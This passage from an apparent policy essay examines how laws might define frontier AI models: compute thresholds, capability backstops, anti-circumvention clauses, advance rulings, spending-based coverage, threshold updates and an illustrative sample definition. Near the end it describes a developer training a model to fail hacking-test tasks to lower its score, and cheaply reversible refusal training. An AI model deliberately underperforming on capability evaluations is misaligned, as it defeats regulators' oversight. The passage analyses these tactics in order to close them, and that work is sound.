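Attempting a rebuttal costs little compared with the duties it could remove. If tests and lawyers cost $200,000 and the stricter duties cost $5 million, a developer can expect to gain from filing whenever its chance of success is above 4 percent. The Commission's small evaluation unit could spend much of its time reading rebuttals. A legislature can at least remove the benefit of delay by keeping the duties in force while the regulator decides.

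### A description for models below the number

ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins, is a good candidate for coverage under a backstop. Its developer trained it with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because it is among the most advanced models for protein design. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that models that handle different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, which makes compute a poor guide here. But the Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose.

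Biden's order would probably have covered ESM3 without that argument, because it set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. When legislators already know which kind of model worries them, a second threshold is simpler than a description, but they still need the description to cover dangers they didn't think to list.

A backstop can depend on an official's decision, as EU designation does, or apply automatically, as the May 2024 wording of SB 1047 would have done. An automatic backstop can cover a model sooner, because the developer knows the model best, but a developer that misinterprets the wording risks a penalty.

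*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises the more serious problem that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under the law. Legislators can reduce this incentive by making the duty to test depend on something else, such as a lower compute threshold.

### Clauses against redesign

The anti-circumvention rule in antidumping law lets officials extend duties to products that a manufacturer has altered slightly. Legislators writing AI laws could copy this rule or write more detailed rules for counting compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes such counting rules for four techniques.

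| Technique | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it only above 15 percent of the original training compute |
| Distillation and other reuse of models | Allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold |
| Expanding a smaller model | Allow for a compute saving of 20 to 76 percent |
| Longer answers | Consider the computation used for answers; 100 to 1,000 times more usually saves about 100-fold in training |

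The 15 percent figure comes from the random variation in a model's loss, which is about 1 percent. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore want a 2 percent improvement before they conclude that extra training has helped. In the scaling law they use, that takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, an increase of 14.4 percent, which they round up.

But loss is a poor guide to what reasoning training does. OpenAI probably used less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute to give o1 its much higher science scores, so that compute would not have counted under the 15 percent rule. The rule also gives developers a new threshold to stay under. A developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tune it with another 14.9 percent, for a total of 1.03 × 10^26, and none of the fine-tuning would count.

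The evidence for the distillation allowance varies widely. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Another distilled model, MiniMA, used a fiftieth of the compute of the model it learned from, though it may not have been as capable. Even if a law multiplied the small hacking model's 10^24 operations by 50, the total would be 5 × 10^25, half the American threshold.

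A general clause could instead let the regulator cover any model that a developer had altered or split up to avoid the law. The clause would cover avoidance methods that nobody had foreseen, but the regulator would need internal plans, like those that hurt Ford's case, to show why a training run had stopped below the threshold. The legislature should also specify whether the clause overrides exclusions, because American pipe producers lost their case on that point.

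### Rulings before training

Importers can get advance rulings from Customs, but a ruling binds the agency only if the goods match the importer's description. Customs publishes its rulings and generally has to invite public comment before revoking one that has been in effect for at least 60 days.

AI developers have nothing quite like this. According to its *AI Act* page, the European Commission runs an AI Act Service Desk that offers information and support, but the page does not describe the desk's answers as binding.

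A binding ruling would work best for disputes about how to count training operations. A developer that planned to join ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, could find out in advance whether the regulator would count 10^25 or 10^26. If coverage depended on a capability, the regulator could give only a conditional answer, for example that the law will not cover the model if it scores below 60 percent on a named test. The ruling would also have to lapse if the developer later changed the model materially.

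Rulings take staff time. If each one took two people three months, a team of 36 could issue 72 a year and do nothing else. Publishing the rulings would let other developers use them, though the regulator would have to remove trade secrets first. A ruling's protection also seems limited, since Novosteel's ruling on a tariff code did not protect it from antidumping duties. A developer with a ruling from California could similarly find itself unexpectedly covered in New York if officials there counted operations differently.

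### Duties on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these counting problems by regulating large developers instead of particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It combines this threshold with a description of the research, which must aim at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and adapt or reason roughly as well as a typical person.

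One of their examples is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A spending threshold would cover OpenAI, and the resulting duties could extend to every model the company makes. They could also address dangers that no single model creates. For example, a spy might steal a training method, or a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge might work with a weaker model that has it. The regulator would not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company could report regularly on dangerous abilities in any of its systems.

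*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes. They would still have to separate the covered research from the rest. If a search company spent $1.5 billion on research computing and attributed 60 percent of it to general-purpose models, its covered spending would be $900 million, but a regulator might suspect that the true share was 70 percent, or $1.05 billion. A company could also divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that banking and labor law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be fairly obvious among so few firms.

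Spending is a better measure than revenue for a well-funded start-up with no sales. The start-up with three billion dollars would come under their definition as soon as it planned to spend more than one billion of it in a year.

A billion-dollar spending threshold would not cover a small company that distills a hacking model for $830,000. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a related objection to SB 1047 that also applies to this threshold. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, he asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks.

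Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a mixed design in which training one model above 10^26 brings the whole company under the law. California's safety frameworks for large developers are fairly close to this. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering another proposal, a self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind all frontier developers, but someone would still have to define "frontier developer."

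### Keeping the definition current

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the EU thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which is secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that there is no formula for adjusting the thresholds automatically.

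The article gives algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons to change the threshold. Better algorithms can justify lowering it, but cheaper hardware can justify raising it, because it brings a growing number of ordinary models above 10^25. The Commission therefore has to decide whether the threshold should follow the leading models or a fixed level of danger.

In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The act already lets providers argue that they are exceptions, so the experts may have wanted a clearer procedure. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

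An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In September, *Beyond Training* listed the 10^25 threshold as still in force, and it appears not to have changed since.

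Postponing the criteria could matter if the threshold rises. A threshold of 10^26 would have removed the presumption from 31 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. The Commission could have designated any of the 31 individually, but it would have had to justify each designation itself, using the criteria it had postponed.

California's Department of Technology reassesses the definitions every year but can only recommend changes, so any change requires the legislature to act. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, worries that legal definitions will diverge further. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, to develop a dynamic definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks.

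A federal agency might be slow to update a threshold. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, public notice and comment can take several months to several years, and White House review of significant rules typically adds several more months. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, a threshold that was right at the start of an 18-month process would be four times too high by the end. Congress can shorten the process by statute, and agencies can sometimes skip steps for good cause. Developers would also need protection if the threshold fell during a training run. A law could provide this by applying the threshold in force when training began.

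*Legal Considerations* describes another approach, borrowed from chemical regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known chemical substances, and anything not on it counts as new and gets extra scrutiny. An AI regulator could similarly exempt a model from the strictest duties once the regulator understood the model's abilities and risks. Because the definition would depend on what the regulator knows, there would be no compute figure to revise, but officials would have to decide when they understood a model well enough.

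### How AI models differ from imported goods

The customs rule that judges a product by its condition on arrival works poorly for models that people can copy and modify after release. The November 2026 chip rule, which takes account of later changes, is a better precedent. The customs evidence about vague exclusions still applies, because Fedmet won through wording that had no cut-off. Such wording is easier to exploit when the product can be changed, and mixing some chemistry data into a training set is probably simpler than adding alumina to every brick.

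A more troublesome difference is that developers could not get a refund. AI regulators could make them comply during a dispute, much as importers usually pay first and argue later, but nobody would refund the cost of unnecessary tests. Wrongly leaving a model uncovered could be much worse. Suppose an uncovered model has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and safety requirements would halve that chance. The requirements would prevent $10 million in expected damage, so they would be worth imposing at a cost of $5 million even though the model would probably have been harmless.

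AI law should therefore tolerate more over-inclusion than customs law does, at least where the duties are light. It should also be slower to resolve ambiguity in the company's favor. The American brick industry bore the loss when the courts held Resco to its vague petition, but the public would bear the loss if a drafting mistake left a dangerous model outside the law. This argument is weaker for criminal penalties, where fair notice matters more.

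Customs officials handle so many imports that they need codes they can apply quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier firms in the United States, so a regulator could study each one closely. There is therefore less need for a quick numeric test for frontier AI than for imports, though that need would return if thousands of small companies began distilling capable models.

With so few developers, there may also be nobody to complain. American steel and brick producers noticed the competing imports, asked Commerce to act and paid lawyers to pursue the cases. An AI company may want a competitor regulated, but it cannot inspect the competitor's training records the way a steel producer can buy and measure an imported rod. Some of that information would have to come from whistleblowers, cloud companies and mandatory records. Otherwise, mistakes about coverage could last longer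 than they do in trade law.

Tariff judges also had decades of precedent, and two courts still disagreed about Ford's vans. Courts have hardly begun to interpret phrases like "high-impact capabilities", so such wording will probably be more uncertain at first than the customs record suggests. The evidence on redesign depends much less on precedent, because Deacero and Nvidia needed only a published number and a reason to stay below it.

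### A sample definition

The following definition combines a number, a backstop and an exclusion with a cut-off. Its figures are invented.

1. **Number.** The law covers an AI model if the developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of private training data.
2. **Backstop.** The law also covers a model that solves at least as many tasks in the regulator's hacking test as a reference model, which the regulator named when the law took effect. Testers may use tools and up to $1,000 of computing per task. An ability counts if someone who had the model's parameters could restore it for less than $100,000.
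3. **Exclusion.** Paragraph 1 does not apply to a model that only forecasts the weather, if text and computer code make up less than 1 percent of its training data, measured in uncompressed bytes. The exclusion does not affect paragraph 2.
4. **Duty to test.** A developer must run the hacking test on any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or on more than one billion tokens of a covered model's output.

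Because the reference model fixes the standard, the regulator can replace old tests without changing it. The exclusion needs both its number and its description. A chatbot developer with 60 terabytes of text could bring text below 1 percent of the training data by adding 6,000 terabytes of satellite images, but the chatbot would still not meet the description, which covers only models that do nothing but forecast the weather.

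Paragraph 1 does not cover the small hacking model that a company distilled with 10^24 operations, but if the company used 20 billion tokens from a covered model, it has to run the test. If the small model solves 96 of 200 tasks and the reference model solves 90, the law covers the small model, but the company could dispute such a narrow result. If the small model had an independent 48 percent chance of solving each task, its score would typically vary by about seven tasks between runs. Averaging five runs would reduce that to about three, so the definition should specify the number of runs.

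The company might instead train the model to fail some tasks, to bring its score down to 80. If a buyer could undo this with 1 percent of the original training compute, the cost would be about $8,300, so the ability would still count. The definition works less well if the company bought its training data from a broker and didn't know that a covered model had generated it. The company might then never run the test, and the regulator would have to find the model another way.

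Suppose another developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, finds that it beats the reference model, and disables its hacking ability before release. If the developer only trained the model to refuse, and someone with the parameters could reverse that training for $300, the law covers the model. This holds even if the developer keeps the parameters on its own computers, because the test in paragraph 2 is what someone who had them could do. If restoring the ability would cost $2 million, the law does not cover the model, much as the graphics exclusions did not cover Atlas Power's boards.

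That result may not last. At the rate Heim and Koessler cite for chips, cheaper computing alone would bring the $2 million cost below $100,000 in about nine years. If better training methods also halved the computation needed every nine months, it would take less than two and a half years. The definition therefore has to specify when to measure the cost. Measuring it only at release would settle permanently whether the law covers a model, while measuring it every year could bring an old model under the law after thousands of people had downloaded it.
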